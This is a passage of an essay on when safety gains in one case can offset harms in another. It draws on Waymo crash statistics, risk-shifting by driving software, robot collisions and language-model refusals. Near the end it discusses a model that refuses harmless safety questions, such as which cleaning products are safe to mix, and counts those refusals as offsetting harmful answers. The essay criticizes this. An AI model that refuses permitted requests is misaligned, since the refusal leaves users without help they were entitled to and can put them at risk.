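These figures support Waymo better than the overall average does. If each group is safer, nobody has to argue that passengers' safety makes up for harm to pedestrians. The GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from an association of state road safety officials, criticizes people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. That criticism is fair when a driverless car replaces a more dangerous human driver and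 everyone on the road benefits.

The data can't yet settle the question for deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner give an example safety target of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a record with no deaths would still fall just short of showing that the cars meet it, let alone a separate target for pedestrians. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

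Averages over cities can hide differences as well. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was 4% higher (Benzinga, 2026), though the study's lead researcher cautioned that the sample there was small. If a larger sample confirmed the Austin result, the improvement in Phoenix would not offset the added risk to people in Austin.

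Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. A driverless car that stops in the road when it is confused may avoid a collision but block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of driverless taxis interfering with its work. Eleven came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs emergency services unusually often. None of the incidents had definitively injured anyone, but a delay can harm someone far from the car.

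Software can also shift risk on purpose. Goodall discusses a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car on a motorway, moves away from the truck and towards the small car. The aim is to minimise total harm, presumably because a collision with the small car would be less severe overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes, and drivers of small cars, who were never asked, would have slightly more. Goodall thinks the public might accept such behaviour if the company explained it openly and justified it well.

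A car can take on more risk itself to lower the risk to others. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenes with a car that considered only its own risk, only other people's risk, or everyone's. Compared with considering only its own risk, considering everyone's raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put itself in too much danger. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so the figures may differ in real traffic.

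This transfer is easier to defend than the one in the patent. The passenger benefits from the trip, can be told about the extra risk and, unlike a cyclist sharing the road, chose to take the car.

Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should mean meeting a set of constraints, one of which may be a limit on total risk. They observe that the US road safety regulator already works in a similar way. It can order a recall when it finds a pattern of dangerous behaviour, and historically it has not considered whether the vehicle is safer overall. One recall concerned software that let vehicles roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen suggest that people would still regard rolling stops as an unreasonable risk even if a study showed that they prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall.

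I find the rolling stops less clear-cut than they do, because the study they imagine would be a reason to reconsider the law. Recalls are easier to justify when the manufacturer can fix a defect and keep the car's other advantages. If a car prevents a hundred injuries but causes five through a software fault, it should still prevent the hundred once the fault is fixed, so those hundred are no reason to leave the fault in place.

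### Conditions for a fair offset

These cases suggest four conditions under which extra safety in one episode might make up for a breach in another:

- **Harm adds up linearly.** One more unit of cost does as much harm in a bad episode as one less unit prevents in a good one.
- **The same people gain and lose, or they consent.**
- **The harm is reversible, or the victim can be compensated.**
- **The surplus is a real benefit** to somebody, and not just a lower score.

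Linearity and real benefit concern the way cost measures harm. Let h(c) be the harm from an episode with cost c. With a budget of 25, an average constraint treats an episode with a cost of 50 as cancelled by one with a cost of 0. That is correct only if

h(50) − h(25) = h(25) − h(0).

If harm is proportional to cost, the bad episode does as much extra harm as the good one prevents. If harm grows with the square of cost, the bad episode does three times as much extra harm as the good one prevents (1,875 versus 625). And if costs up to 25 do no harm at all, as with a medicine that is safe below a certain dose, the good episode prevents no harm and can't make up for the bad one.

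A designer can fix both problems by replacing the cost with a better measure of harm. That doesn't help with the question of who bears the harm, because even a perfect measure gives the same average when an injury moves from one person to another. One remedy is a separate limit for each group, such as pedestrians, cyclists and passengers:

E[C_g] ≤ d_g for every group g.

If each group has its own safety constraint, passengers' safety can no longer offset harm to pedestrians, although one pedestrian's safety can still offset harm to another. Smaller groups protect people better but contain less data, and the Waymo figures are already based on fewer than ten injury crashes in each group.

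The four conditions are too strict if an offset has to meet all of them. Death in a plane crash is irreversible and the victim can't be compensated, yet most people think it reasonable to let aircraft fly. It is reasonable because passengers share the risk and agree to it. Compensation matters most when the risk isn't shared or agreed to. If a delivery robot scratches a stranger's car, the robot's owner can pay for the repair, which leaves the stranger roughly where they started. But the money has to reach the person who suffered the damage, and careful driving near somebody else's car doesn't compensate them.

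Money also can't always make up for putting someone at risk. When Goodall wrote, the US transport department valued preventing one death at $9.4 million. He points out that officials use this figure to decide which safety improvements to buy, and that it doesn't allow anyone to kill a person by paying $9.4 million. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. A 50% risk to one person would then count as much worse than a 1% risk to each of 50 people, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

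It seems better, then, to require linearity and real benefit in every case, and to require that the risk be shared, accepted or genuinely compensated. The aviation rule and the recalls suggest also requiring that nobody could reasonably have avoided the breach while keeping the benefit. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that more fault tolerance is impractical before the numerical limits for hidden failures matter. Without this requirement, a company with an excellent average could leave cheap repairs undone.

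People can consent to a general level of risk without knowing the details if they have good reason to trust whoever sets the limits. An aircraft passenger, for example, accepts some risk, usually without knowing the failure rate of a backup valve. It is much harder to say that a pedestrian consents to the risk from driverless cars by crossing the street, since staying at home is not a reasonable alternative.

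### Energy, collisions and refusals

Offsetting is easiest to justify for energy use. When a delivery company buys fuel for its whole fleet, using too much on one trip costs the company money, and using less on another saves the same company money.

Even for energy, low use at one time doesn't always make up for high use at another. Electricity may cost far more at peak demand. If heavy use one day overloads a circuit and cuts power to a hospital ward, low use the next day doesn't help the patients. The designer would need a limit on power at each moment as well as a limit on average use.

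Collisions meet fewer of the conditions. A cost that counts moments of contact is the same for 100 light touches as for 100 moments of crushing force, so harm isn't linear in the cost. A robot that stays three metres away from people when two would be enough may score better without preventing any injury. The person who gets hurt is usually not the one who was given more room, and a serious injury can't be undone.

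A comparison of expected injuries can still be legitimate. If one robot would injure two workers a year and another would injure five, and all the workers face similar risks, each of them has reason to prefer the first robot. But the employer can't use this comparison to justify letting the first robot move faster until it also injures five, because the workers would lose the added safety so that the warehouse could ship more parcels. To make that trade, the employer would need the workers' agreement and would have to offer them something better than their colleagues' safety.

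With language models, the worst kind of offset is letting refusals of harmless requests make up for harmful answers. Suppose a model explains to one user how to make a poison and refuses to tell another which cleaning products are safe to mix. The refusal doesn't protect anyone from the poison, and the second user may now mix the wrong products. The two responses affect different people, the harm may be irreversible, and the developer could have avoided the harmful answer without refusing the harmless question. This is safety compensation of the kind that Peng and colleagues describe, with the added fault that the refusal counted as extra safety leaves the second user worse off.

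Offsetting one harmful answer against another is less objectionable. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 100 requests in a million and a new one to 50, including a few that the old model handled safely. If the people at risk are much the same and nobody can tell in advance who will be affected, everyone has reason to prefer the new model. The argument fails if the new model's harmful answers are concentrated on one group, such as people who ask about eating disorders, and leave that group worse off than before. To find out, the developer would have to check the results for such groups separately.

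Some refusals prevent harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain chemistry question intends to hurt somebody and would succeed with the model's help. Refusing all 10,000 prevents one attack and turns away 9,999 people with ordinary reasons for asking. For a serious enough attack, that may be worth it. But a signed cost score can make the benefit look much larger than one prevented attack. If each refusal scores −10, the 10,000 refusals cancel out 20,000 harmful answers that score +5 each.
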